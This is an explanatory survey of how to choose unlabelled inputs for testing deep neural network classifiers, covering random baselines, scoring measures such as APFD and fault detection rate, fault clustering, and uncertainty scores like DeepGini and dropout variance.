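# Test selection and regression fuzzing for deep neural networks

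## What does it mean to test a neural network when labels are scarce?

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Testing it means running it on inputs not used in training and comparing its outputs with the correct answers, called labels. Most of the data that a network processes in use is unlabelled. Test selection methods are used to choose which inputs a human should label first. Regression fuzzing, a newer, related technique, creates inputs that an updated network gets wrong but the earlier version got right.

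Most of this research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a classifier as a function from an input $x$ to probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$, one for each of $C$ classes. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits has ten classes. If it outputs 0.55 for "4", 0.40 for "9" and small values for the rest, it predicts "4". The prediction doesn't include the 0.40 for "9", but a tester can still see it, and many selection methods start from the probabilities of classes that weren't predicted.

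### Cheap runs, expensive answers

Suppose a hospital has a network that classifies scans, and an archive of scans without diagnoses. Running the network over the archive takes only computing time. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, needed about 840 seconds to rank the entire test set of ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, by how likely a network was to misclassify each image. But a radiologist has to look at each scan to find out whether the network classified it correctly. Li and colleagues note that several annotators usually check one another's labels, and that medical diagnosis also requires specialist knowledge. Even if the network classified the whole archive on the first day, the hospital might have trustworthy diagnoses for only a few hundred scans by the end of the month.

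Labels tend to become scarce once a network leaves the laboratory. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes two typical cases. In the first, a network that has already passed its tests moves to a new setting, where data are plentiful but unlabelled. In the second, a company gets a network from a third party and has to test it on its own users' data, usually without access to the training data. The paper also notes that, although runs are usually cheap, they use up the money themselves when each test needs a flight simulator or a real car.

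Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, rejects using a model to label test data because nobody can guarantee that the labels are accurate, which leaves manual labelling. This is plainly right for the network under test, which would score 100% against its own labels, but less clear for a different and stronger model. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers on testing with few labels, point to Autolabel, a tool that uses a large language model to label data about as precisely as humans and a hundred times as fast. Tools like this probably make labels cheaper for everyday text and photographs. But someone still has to check how often the labelling model errs, and it may err on the same hard inputs as the network under test.

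### Pool, budget, selection

A misprediction is an input on which the network's output differs from the true label. The pool is the unlabelled inputs a tester can choose from, and the budget is the number the tester can label. Test selection means choosing a subset of the pool to label. Test prioritisation means ordering the whole pool so that likely mispredictions come first. Li and colleagues prefer to work on prioritisation because the top of an ordering gives a selection for any budget, while a selection discards the rest of the pool.

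Hu and colleagues define the selection problem formally. Given a network $M$, a pool $X$ and a budget $B$, find the subset of size $B$ on which the network does worst:

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq X,\ |S| = B} \rho(M, S, Y_S)$$

Here $\rho$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, and $Y_S$ stands for the true labels of the inputs in $S$. The tester cannot solve this problem as written, because $Y_S is unknown until those inputs are labeled. Every selection method therefore replaces $\rho$ with a quantity that can be computed without these labels, and the methods differ mainly in which quantity they use.

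The literature has no settled name for this task. Hu and colleagues found 14 terms for it in 46 papers, among them "bug detection", "failure prediction" and "misclassification detection". They use "fault detection" and, like many other researchers, call every misprediction a fault.

### Why a network has no faulty line

When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can often trace the failure to a particular line of code. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) cites the standard glossary of the engineering body IEEE, which defines a software fault as a static defect in the software. A neural network's decisions come from the weights between its neurons, and no single weight contains a rule such as "if there is snow, answer wolf". A wrong answer also doesn't prove that anything is broken, since no statistical model is right every time. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning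 Systems* (2019) adds that the code that builds a network may be free of bugs while the network still misbehaves, because someone set the learning parameters badly or trained it on unrepresentative data. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) covers all these cases by defining a bug as any imperfection in the data, the learning program or the framework that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions, but such a broad definition makes bugs hard to count.

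Mispredictions are easy to count, but the count can overstate how many distinct problems a network has. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) points out that an input such as an image has a huge number of near-identical neighbours, so many errors that show the same defect lie close together. A tester who labels fifty of them has learned about only one problem. In stricter usage, "fault" therefore refers only to a cause that several mispredictions share.

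Such causes can't be observed directly, so researchers estimate them by grouping similar mispredictions. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) collected every misprediction from a network's training and test sets and used VGG-16, a ready-made image network, to turn each image into 512 numbers. They added two numbers for the true and predicted classes, reduced the number of dimensions, and ran an algorithm that finds dense clusters, counting each cluster as one fault. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, 8,055 training and 1,215 test mispredictions formed 85 clusters.

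The total of 85 clusters depends on how the clustering algorithm was configured. The researchers tried several settings and kept the one with the best quality scores. They also dropped 58 test images that fitted no cluster. To check that a cluster reflects a common cause, they retrained the network with 85% of the cluster's images added to the training data and tested it on the remaining 15%. They reasoned that if the images share a cause, training on most of them should also fix the rest. This is a sensible test, but they could run it only on the largest clusters and two of their networks. They call the method an approximation, but its total is still a better guide than the raw count of 1,215, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues were using the same procedure in 2026.

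### Three uses for a labelled sample

A tester may want to find errors, estimate accuracy or collect data for retraining, and a selection method that suits one goal may not suit another. Suppose a network classifies 90% of a pool of 10,000 scans correctly, so that the pool contains 1,000 mispredictions. A good error-finding method might select 100 scans for labeling and find 60 mispredictions among them. That is useful to an engineer who wants errors to study, but taken at face value it would put the network's accuracy at only 40%. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten errors, which gives an estimate close to the true accuracy but leaves the engineer with few errors to study.

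A single sample can both expose failures and estimate accuracy if the tester knows each input's chance of being selected. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, which deliberately favors inputs likely to fail but still aims to estimate accuracy faithfully. It relies on an old statistical principle that inputs with a higher chance of selection should get less weight in the average. In experiments with four networks and three datasets, all four variants of DeepEST produced accurate estimates, and they generally exposed far more mispredictions than existing sampling techniques. *DeepSample* (2024) extends the approach to a family of techniques that differ in how they draw the sample and in what side information they use.

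Retraining calls for a different sample again, the subset that produces the best new network once it is labelled and added to the training data. Mispredictions are natural candidates, and many papers reuse them for retraining, but fifty copies of one mistake probably improve a network little more than a handful would. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on retraining with data that differed from the original training data. No selection method was best in every case, and random selection beat the purpose-built methods once more than 70% of the candidates differed in this way.

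*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* redefines machine learning testing as any activity that reveals or engineers bugs which could help to improve the model. This definition suits a team that trains its own networks. A hospital that bought its network may be unable to retrain it and may only need to know whether to use it, so error finding and estimation are useful even when they don't improve the model.

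A paper's aim depends a good deal on the field it comes from. Of the 90 papers that Hu and colleagues collected up to July 2023, 43 came from software engineering and 32 from machine learning. Error finding makes up half of the goals in the software-engineering papers, and retraining another 35%. In the machine-learning papers, estimation is the most common goal, at 55%. Much of that work needs no new labels because it predicts accuracy from signs such as the drop in a network's average confidence between its training data and the new data. Only three papers addressed a fourth task, picking the best of several networks. The two communities rarely compare their methods with each other's. Only two of the machine-learning papers used software-engineering methods as a baseline, so Hu and colleagues could not say which community's methods a practitioner should prefer.

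### Making inputs, and comparing versions

So far the pool of inputs has been fixed, but a tester can also make new ones, for instance by rotating or darkening an image. Fuzzing does this repeatedly. It alters an existing input, called the seed, keeps the altered copies that look promising, and alters those in turn. Generating inputs this way reduces the need for labelling, because a slightly darkened 4 is still a 4 and keeps the seed's label. However, the tester also has to consider fidelity, the degree to which an altered input still looks natural and keeps its original meaning. Adversarial inputs, which researchers alter on purpose to fool a network, often have low fidelity. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call them mostly unrealistic and regard them as a test of robustness more than of accuracy. Hu and colleagues leave generation out of their survey and list combining it with selection as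 an opportunity for future work.

Testing one network also differs from comparing two. When a team updates a network, the old and new versions may have the same accuracy and still behave differently. An update that fixes 200 old errors and introduces 200 new ones doesn't change the accuracy, but users will notice the new errors, which are called regression faults. Aghababaeyan argues that the original test set often fails to reveal such differences. Comparing versions helps when labels are scarce, because finding inputs on which two classifiers disagree takes no human work, and at least one classifier must be wrong on each of them. A person is needed only to decide which version erred, or whether both did.

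### The usual test beds

Four small image collections recur throughout this research. The sizes below are those that Aghababaeyan and colleagues give.

| Dataset | What it contains | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of objects in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks | 50,000 | 10,000 |
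| SVHN | House numbers from Google Street View | 73,257 | 26,032 |

All four come with complete labels. Experimenters hide the labels, let a method choose its inputs, and then use the labels to count the errors it caught and missed. The networks in these experiments are often only moderately accurate. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used networks with accuracies between about 83% and 88%, so each test set held more than a thousand mispredictions. A more accurate network makes fewer errors, so they are harder to find.

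The choice of data also limits the findings in other ways. Hu and colleagues report that 85 of the 90 papers they surveyed consider only classification. They also report that 27 of 46 error-finding papers searched for errors only in the dataset's original test images, though elsewhere in the survey they put the share at 69%. Those images come from the same source as the training images, whereas data in use tend to drift away from it (distribution shift). Dataset size can also limit which methods are compared. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues included ImageNet in their experiments but left DeepGD out of the comparison because an earlier study had found that DeepGD's efficiency fell substantially on datasets of that scale.

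## How is a selection method scored, and what would random choice achieve?

The simplest way to choose inputs for labelling is to draw them at random from the pool. Random choice needs no computation and no access to the network, and it still finds some errors. A selection method is worth using only if it finds more errors with the same number of labels.

### The random baseline and its ceiling

Suppose a pool contains $N$ inputs and the network mispredicts $K$ of them. If a tester draws $n$ inputs at random, each has a chance of $K/N$ of being a misprediction, so the expected number of mispredictions in the sample is

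$$\frac{nK}{N}$$

Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 1,196 mispredictions. This error rate of about 12% is typical of the small networks in this research. Labeling 500 inputs chosen at random would find 500 × 1,196 / 10,000, or about 60 mispredictions on average, and about 95% of such random selections would find between 46 and 74. A method that finds 70 on one pool may therefore be no better than random choice.

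A perfect method would select only mispredictions until none were left. With 500 labels it would find 500 mispredictions, about 8.4 times the random average. No method can exceed this ratio, which equals $N/K$, and the limit drops once the budget exceeds $K$. With 2,000 labels, random choice finds about 239 mispredictions and a perfect method finds all 1,196, five times as many.

A claim such as "five times better than random" therefore means little without the network's error rate. In the example pool, a method that good finds 299 mispredictions with 500 labels, or about 60%. If the network mispredicts only 100 of the 10,000 inputs, random choice finds five with 500 labels and a method five times better finds 25, so 95% of the labels still go to inputs that the network got right. If the network mispredicts a quarter of the pool, no method can be more than four times better than random.

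### Scores for a fixed budget

The most direct score is the share of the selected inputs that the network mispredicts. If a selection of $n$ inputs contains $m$ mispredictions, its share is $m/n$. Random choice scores $K/N$ on average, or 0.12 in the example pool. When the budget exceeds the number of mispredictions in the pool, even a perfect method scores below 1. For example, a method that selects 2,000 inputs from the example pool and finds every misprediction scores 0.60.

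Test relative coverage corrects for this by comparing the selection with the best possible one of the same size:

$$\text{TRC} = \frac{m}{\min(n, K)}$$

*MetaSel* (2025), which introduces a selection method for fine-tuned networks, explains the denominator using a pool containing 20 mispredictions and a budget of ten labels. A perfect selection finds ten errors, the most that the budget allows. Dividing by 20 would give it a score of only 0.5, while dividing by ten, the smaller number, gives it the full score of 1.

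When the budget $n$ is at most $K$, test relative coverage equals the share, and random choice still scores $K/N$. For larger budgets, random choice scores $n/N$, which grows with the budget. A tester who labels 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs at random can then expect a score of 0.5, so a high score at a large budget is weak evidence of a good method.

*Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) avoids this problem by averaging test relative coverage over several budgets, from a tenth of $K$ up to $K$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also scores methods by test relative coverage. Calculating this measure requires $K$, which experimenters know because they have all the labels. A hospital with an unlabelled archive can calculate the share of errors in its own selection, but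 not test relative coverage.

### Scoring a whole ordering

A prioritisation method orders the entire pool, so researchers usually score it by how early the mispredictions appear. The standard measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD, which comes from the testing of ordinary software. Imagine a graph with the proportion of the pool labelled so far on the horizontal axis and the proportion of mispredictions found so far on the vertical axis. APFD is the area under that curve. If $o_1, \dots, o_K$ are the places of the mispredictions in the ordering, then

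$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_K}{NK} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

Suppose a method orders five inputs and puts the two mispredicted inputs in places 1 and 3. The places add up to 4, so APFD is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7. The best order puts the mispredicted inputs in places 1 and 2 and scores 0.8, while the worst puts them in places 4 and 5 and scores 0.2. In a random order, each mispredicted input is in place 3 on average, so the expected score is 0.5.

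Random order has an expected APFD of 0.5 for any pool, but the best possible score, $1 - K/(2N)$, depends on the error rate. It is about 0.94 in the example pool and only 0.75 for a network that mispredicts half of its inputs, so the same APFD can be close to perfect for one network and mediocre for another. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) corrects for this by dividing the area under a method's curve by the area under the ideal curve. A perfect order then scores 1 for any network, and random order scores a little over 0.5.

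The measure also has limits that researchers knew from ordinary software. *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021), a literature review, points out that APFD gives all tests the same cost and all faults the same severity. APFD also assumes that someone will eventually run every test. Here that would mean labelling the whole pool, which the tester does not have the budget to do.

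This assumption can put two methods in the wrong order. Suppose a pool of ten inputs contains four mispredictions. Method A ranks them 1st, 2nd, 9th and 10th, and method B ranks them 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th. APFD is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so B looks better. But a tester who can label only two inputs finds two mispredictions with A and none with B. Test relative coverage at that budget is 1 for A and 0 for B.

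One fix is to calculate APFD over the selected inputs only, and *MetaSel* gives a formula of this kind. However, the score then depends only on the order of the errors found, not on how many the selection missed. A selection of ten inputs scores 0.95 if it has a single misprediction, in first place, but only 0.60 if it has eight, in places 1 to 8. The literature review describes a normalised version of APFD that also takes into account the proportion of faults found, which is safer when the tester stops early.

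APFD is undefined when a pool contains no errors, because the formula then divides by zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) found that some studies of ordinary software had recorded a score of 1 in such cases. With that scoring, if half of the test runs contain no failures and the other half score 0.5, a method no better than random averages 0.75. Large image pools nearly always contain some errors, but a small pool tested on an accurate network might contain none.

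### Why count causes?

All the measures so far count every misprediction equally, even if a tester has already seen many like it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues object to this in their paper on DeepGD, a selection method that looks for inputs that are both uncertain and varied. They argue that testers of ordinary software try to find as many distinct faults as they can, rather than maximise the number of failed tests.

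They illustrate the point with two selections of the same size. In one, the network mispredicts 70% of the inputs, but many of the errors closely resemble one another. In the other it mispredicts only 40%, but the errors are more varied. They prefer the varied selection, and they score selections by the fault detection rate:

$$\text{FDR}(S) = \frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|, |F|)}$$

Here $|F_S|$ is the number of distinct faults that the selection $S$ exposes, $|S|$ is its size, and $|F|$ is the number of faults that the whole dataset exposes. Suppose there are four faults and each selection has ten inputs. The varied selection contains four mispredictions, each from a different fault, so it scores 4/4, or 100%. If the seven mispredictions in the repetitive selection come from only two faults, it scores 2/4, or 50%. The repetitive selection then has the lower fault detection rate, even though 70%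 of its inputs are mispredicted, compared with 40% for the varied selection.

The argument is persuasive for a team that wants to learn what is wrong with its network, but less so for someone who wants to know how much harm the network will do. A fault behind 200 mispredictions probably affects more patients than a fault behind three, yet both add one to $|F_S|$. The rarer fault can still be more dangerous, so a safety team might want to count both faults and mispredictions.

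Random choice also does much better when the score counts faults. Suppose the 1,196 mispredictions in the example pool come from 85 faults of equal size, about 14 mispredictions each. A random sample of 500 contains 5% of the pool, so the chance that it misses all 14 mispredictions from a given fault is about $0.95^{14}$, or 0.49. Random choice would therefore expose about half of the faults, giving a fault detection rate of about 0.5, compared with a test relative coverage of 0.12. A perfect method would score only about twice as high. If the faults were unequal in size, random choice would expose fewer, because it would select from the large ones repeatedly and miss many of the small ones.

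### Estimating faults by clustering

The fault detection rate requires a count of faults, which researchers usually estimate with the method by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. It groups mispredictions by their VGG-16 features and counts each cluster as one fault. The method includes training errors to give the clustering more examples, and adds the true and predicted classes to capture how the network under test went wrong. UMAP then reduces the 514 numbers for each image to fewer, because points in a space with hundreds of dimensions lie so far apart that dense groups are hard to find. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, accepts dense regions of any shape and sets isolated images aside as noise. It requires a minimum cluster size but not a preset number of clusters.

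Each of six combinations of network and dataset gave between 85 and 187 clusters. A network with more errors didn't always have more clusters. The network with 85 clusters, which classifies handwritten digits, made more than three times as many errors as the one with 187, which classifies CIFAR-10 images. Between 3% and 9% of the test mispredictions fitted no cluster, and the researchers excluded them.

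The researchers chose their settings using two quality scores that run from −1 to 1 and are high when clusters are compact and well separated. The chosen settings scored between 0.53 and 0.75. There were too many images to inspect individually, so the researchers looked at colour charts of the features in each cluster and judged that most clusters had a common pattern. This is evidence that VGG-16 extracts similar features from the images in a cluster, but it doesn't establish that the network under test got them wrong for the same reason.

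### Do the clusters correspond to causes?

The retraining experiment tests this more directly. For each of the ten largest clusters from two CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers added most of the cluster's images to the training data and held out the rest, using five random splits per cluster. Before retraining, each network misclassified every image in its clusters. Afterwards, the two networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in the other clusters.

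The large gap supports the idea that images in a cluster share something that retraining can fix. The researchers suggest that other clusters also improve because fixing one fault partly fixes related ones. But any retraining may change some of the network's answers on difficult images, and retraining without any added cluster would show how much of the 28% comes from that. The clustering uses the true and predicted classes, so a cluster may contain mostly cats misclassified as dogs. Retraining on those images could improve results within the cluster simply by making the network more likely to answer "cat", without fixing any more specific cause of the errors.

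A stricter test needs errors whose causes are known. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, created such errors for six networks used in cars. They took images that a network handled correctly and altered them until it failed, for instance by adding a mask or sunglasses to a driver's face, or by blurring or darkening the picture. They then mixed these images with the network's ordinary errors and ran 99 combinations of feature extraction, dimension reduction and clustering to see which recovered the known causes.

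A cause counted as covered if at least 90% of the images in some cluster had it. The table gives the average share of causes covered for four ready-made image networks, each used with UMAP.

| Image network | Clustering with DBSCAN | Clustering with HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 96.7% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 28.3% |
| Inception-V3 | 100% | 47.9% |
| Xception | 90.0% | 51.7% |

With every image network, DBSCAN covered far more of the causes than HDBSCAN, its newer relative. The combination used for the fault estimate, VGG-16 with UMAP and HDBSCAN, covered fewer than half. Its clusters were also more mixed, with the most common known cause accounting for an average of 74.0% of the images in a cluster, against 94.3% with DBSCAN. The choice of image network mattered much less than the choice of clustering algorithm. Further training of VGG-16 on the networks' own test images reduced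 coverage with DBSCAN from 96.7% to 16.7%.

Even with the good combinations, the number of clusters was a poor count of causes. With VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN, 174 clusters covered 28 of the 29 pairings of a network with a known cause, about six clusters for each. Across the eight best combinations, the total for the same 29 pairings ranged from 18 clusters to 284. Attaoui and colleagues don't regard the duplicates as a serious problem, because an engineer looking through the clusters can quickly recognise a repeated cause, but they are one for a measure that counts each cluster as one fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues treat their number of clusters as a minimum number of faults, but these results suggest the count could just as well be several times too high.

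Rare causes were harder to recover. The combination with VGG-16 and DBSCAN covered every cause that accounted for more than 18% of the failing images, but only 85% of the less common ones. No combination did well on causes below 5%. A pool with dozens of faults will have many that are this rare, and a clustering algorithm may treat their images as noise or group them with images from other faults.

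These results don't carry over directly to the original estimate, because Attaoui and colleagues did not add the true and predicted classes to the features, and because blurring or darkening is easier to recognise than most natural causes of error. They could check natural errors only roughly, in three networks whose images came from a simulator with known settings. There, VGG-16 with DBSCAN again covered every cause they had identified, and the largest cause in each cluster made up 87% of it on average. The published comparisons of selection methods are worth repeating with DBSCAN to see whether the rankings hold.

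So far, mainly one research group has used the estimate. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) introduced a technique for predicting a test set's fault detection rate before anyone labels it, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used the clustering again in 2026. Lionel Briand co-wrote both papers, as well as the original estimate, DeepGD and the comparison of 99 combinations. The work on known causes is therefore a careful check, but it is not independent of the group that developed the estimate.

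If the clustering splits every fault into six clusters, a comparison between two selection methods may still rank them correctly, because both methods gain from the split. A bias towards one kind of method would distort the comparison more. DeepGD's evaluation may have such a bias, because DeepGD uses VGG-16 features to choose varied images and the evaluation uses VGG-16 features to decide which errors count as distinct. Images that are far apart in those features are likely to fall into different clusters whether or not their errors have different causes.

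Aghababaeyan and colleagues also examined whether a varied sample might reach more fault clusters simply because it reaches more clusters of any kind. They clustered the whole test set for two networks, drew random samples of 100 to 400 images, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of ordinary clusters and the number of fault clusters in a sample. This eases the concern for random samples, but the result doesn't necessarily apply to a method that deliberately selects images spread out in VGG-16's feature space.

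The choice of measure has changed one conclusion. In preliminary experiments, the same researchers found no significant correlation between the variety of a sample and its share of mispredictions. They suspected that near-duplicate errors were hiding the effect, so they counted clusters of errors as faults instead. Their preferred measure of variety then correlated with the number of faults in all 30 combinations of network, dataset and sample size. Both this measure and the clusters use VGG-16 features, so repeating the experiment with clusters built on a different image network would help show how much of the correlation comes from the shared features.

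## Can a network's own uncertainty point to its errors?

The measures in the previous section need true labels, so a tester cannot use them to decide which inputs to label. An uncertainty score needs only the network's output probabilities, and it is high when no class is clearly more probable than the others. The tester sorts the pool by this score and labels the highest-scoring inputs first.

### The Gini score

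The best-known method of this kind is DeepGini, which Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) explain by imagining a bag of objects. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The matching bag holds nine cat tokens and one dog token. If you draw a token, put it back and draw again, the chance that both draws give the same animal is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the chance that they differ is 0.18. For an output of 0.5 and 0.5, that chance is 0.5.

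The Gini score is this chance of two different draws:

$$G(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i^2$$

The DeepGini score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all $C$ classes are equally probable. The maximum is $1 - 1/C$, or 0.9 for ten classes. The name comes from Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a set is.

To rank a pool, the tester runs every input through the network once, computes its score and sorts the inputs from highest to lowest. This requires no training data or access to the network's internal activity. In an example from Feng and colleagues with four inputs and three classes, the outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have Gini scores of 0.64, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.34, so the tester labels the inputs in that order.

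### Entropy, margin and top probability

Three other scores use the same probabilities. Entropy is $-\sum p_i \log p_i$. The margin score is one minus the gap between the two largest probabilities, so a higher score means more uncertainty. The simplest score is one minus the largest probability.

All four scores put the four inputs above in the same order. With only two classes, they always agree on the order. If the larger probability is $m$, the smaller is $1-m$, and the Gini score is $2m(1-m)$, one minus the margin is $2(1-m)$, and one minus the top probability is $1-m$. These three scores and entropy all fall steadily as $m$ rises from 0.5 to 1.

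With three classes they can disagree, as these two outputs show.

| Score | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.50 | 0.56 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.69 | 0.95 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| One minus margin | 1.00 | 0.60 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| One minus top probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The Gini score and entropy rise when the probability outside the top class is spread over several classes. The margin depends only on the two most likely classes, and the top-probability score depends only on the most likely one.

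### Which score would be ideal?

Suppose $r(x)$ is the chance that the network mispredicts input $x$. The expected number of mispredictions in a selection is the sum of $r(x)$ over its inputs, so the best selection of $n$ inputs consists of the $n$ with the largest $r(x)$.

The network's probabilities would reveal $r(x)$ if they were perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8 on 1,000 scans, it classifies about 800 of them correctly. The chance of error is then exactly one minus the top probability:

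$$r(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

A calibrated network would be wrong on 50% of inputs with the table's output (0.5, 0.5, 0) and on 40% of inputs with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The margin and the top-probability score rank these outputs correctly, but the Gini score and entropy do not. The margin can still misrank other outputs because it ignores how much probability lies outside the two leading classes.

If the true class of an input follows the output probabilities, as calibration assumes, the Gini score is also an exact chance of error, but for a classifier that guesses at random from those probabilities. A real classifier always chooses the most probable class, so its chance of error is usually lower. This interpretation therefore makes the Gini score plausible but does not make it optimal. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is "almost equivalent" and prefer their formula partly because squares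 are easier to compute than logarithms.

When a network is less confident, its Gini score depends more on how the other classes share the remaining probability. Let $q$ be one minus the top probability in a ten-class network. If a single rival class holds all of $q$, the Gini score is $2q - 2q^2$. If the other nine classes share it equally, the score is $2q - \tfrac{10}{9}q^2$. At $q = 0.05$ the two Gini values are 0.095 and 0.097, so the Gini score and the top-probability score rank confident predictions in nearly the same order. At $q = 0.3$ the Gini values are 0.42 and 0.50.

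An even split between two classes also gets a Gini score of 0.50, so the two inputs tie, although a calibrated network would be wrong 30% of the time on the first and 50% of the time on the even split. Entropy ranks them in the wrong order, giving 1.27 to the input with the 30% chance of error and 0.69 to the even split. The scores therefore disagree most about the uncertain inputs near the top of the ordering, which are the only ones a tester with a small budget labels.

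Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that the top probability is the best guide to a network's errors. Calibration describes the average over all inputs with similar outputs, and the network may be more likely to misclassify some of those inputs than others. A method that also uses the training data or the network's internal activity could in principle tell them apart.

### When calibration is poor

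Networks are often poorly calibrated, but their uncertainty can still rank inputs by risk of error. Suppose a network is right on 95% of the scans to which it gives a top probability of 0.99, and on 70% of those to which it gives 0.90. It is overconfident in both cases, but sorting the scans from most to least uncertain still puts the riskier ones first.

Ranking by uncertainty can fail when a network is more overconfident on some inputs than on others. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the network gives its images a top probability of 0.95 but classifies only 60% of them correctly. Images from the old scanner get 0.90, and the network classifies 90% of them correctly. A tester who starts with the lowest top probabilities will label the old scanner's images first, even though the network is more often right about them. Ranking by Gini score, entropy or margin would probably fail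 in the same way, since none of them can put a confident error near the top.

Researchers have tried to correct the probabilities before ranking. FAST recalculates them from selected features of the network, and NNS averages each input's probabilities with those of similar inputs. Li and colleagues compared both with the plain Gini score on six unaltered test sets. FAST had a lower APFD than the Gini score on all six, and NNS had a lower one on five. NNS did slightly better in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), where it beat the Gini score in eight of 14 combinations of network and dataset, tied in two and lost in four. Its largest gain was only 0.012 on a scale where a perfect ordering scores 1. These corrections seem to add little on ordinary test data.

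### The first DeepGini experiments

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini in 2019 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with two networks for each. They ranked the original test images, then a larger pool that also included adversarial images from four attack methods. They compared DeepGini with seven families of coverage measures, which rank inputs by how much of the network's internal activity they exercise or by how far that activity departs from what the training data produced.

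The paper scores each ordering by APFD, rescaled so that the worst possible order gets 0, the best gets 1 and random order averages 0.5. It gives full results for one network, LeNet-5 on MNIST. DeepGini scored 0.984 on the 10,000 original images, and the best coverage measure scored 0.658. With almost 40,000 adversarial images added, the scores were 0.991 and 0.503. DeepGini took 0.45 seconds to rank the original images, while one of the coverage measures took more than nine hours.

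The researchers also used the rankings to choose images for retraining. They split the adversarial images into two halves, ranked one half, and added its first 10% to the training data. They then measured accuracy on the other half, which was zero for every network before retraining. Averaged over the eight networks, accuracy reached 96% with DeepGini's ranking and between 83% and 85% with the coverage measures' rankings. Their table has no result for randomly chosen images, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the ranking and how much from simply training on adversarial images.

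The experiments strongly support using output probabilities rather than coverage, but they don't show whether the Gini score is the best way to use those probabilities. Feng and colleagues did not compare it with entropy, margin or top probability. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) later found that entropy and top probability work as well as the Gini score.

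### Running the network many times

The scores so far use a single run per input. Another approach is to disturb the network slightly, run it again and see whether its answer changes. Monte Carlo dropout does this by switching off a random set of neurons on each run. Dropout began as a training technique, to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely. Here the tester keeps it switched on during testing and runs each input $k$ times. If $p_i^{(j)}$ is the probability of class $i$ on run $j$, the variance score is

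$$V(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \mathrm{var}\left(p_i^{(1)}, \dots, p_i^{(k)}\right)$$

This score responds to a different kind of uncertainty. High variance suggests that the network learned too little about similar inputs, and that small changes to the network would change its answer. But if a badly written digit could be a 4 or a 9, every run might give each class a probability of 0.5. The variance would then be zero, even though the network has an even chance of being wrong.

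In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) compared top probability with three dropout scores, several coverage measures and measures of distance from the training data. For the dropout scores, they ran each input 50 times and switched off each neuron with a probability of 0.25 or 0.35, depending on the network. The first score is the variance, and the second is the variance divided by the top probability. The third, which they call the KL score, counts how often each class wins across the runs and measures how far these counts are from an even split.

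Their tests covered eight combinations of network and dataset from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 89% and 99.6%. They calculated each score's Kendall correlation with misprediction. This statistic compares mispredicted inputs with correctly classified ones in pairs, and is high when the mispredicted input usually has the higher uncertainty.

| Score | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
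|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| KL score | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Dropout variance | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Coverage measures | −0.11 | 0.24 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that top probability and the KL score were the best scores they tested. Top probability had a higher correlation than dropout variance in all eight combinations, although it needs one run instead of 50.

The maximum possible value of these correlations depends on the network's error rate $e$. If no two inputs share a score, even a perfect ordering reaches only about $\sqrt{2e(1-e)}$. The most accurate network mispredicted 0.43% of its test images, which puts its maximum at about 0.09. The correlation for its dropout variance was 0.090, which looks very weak but is close to what a perfect ordering would reach.

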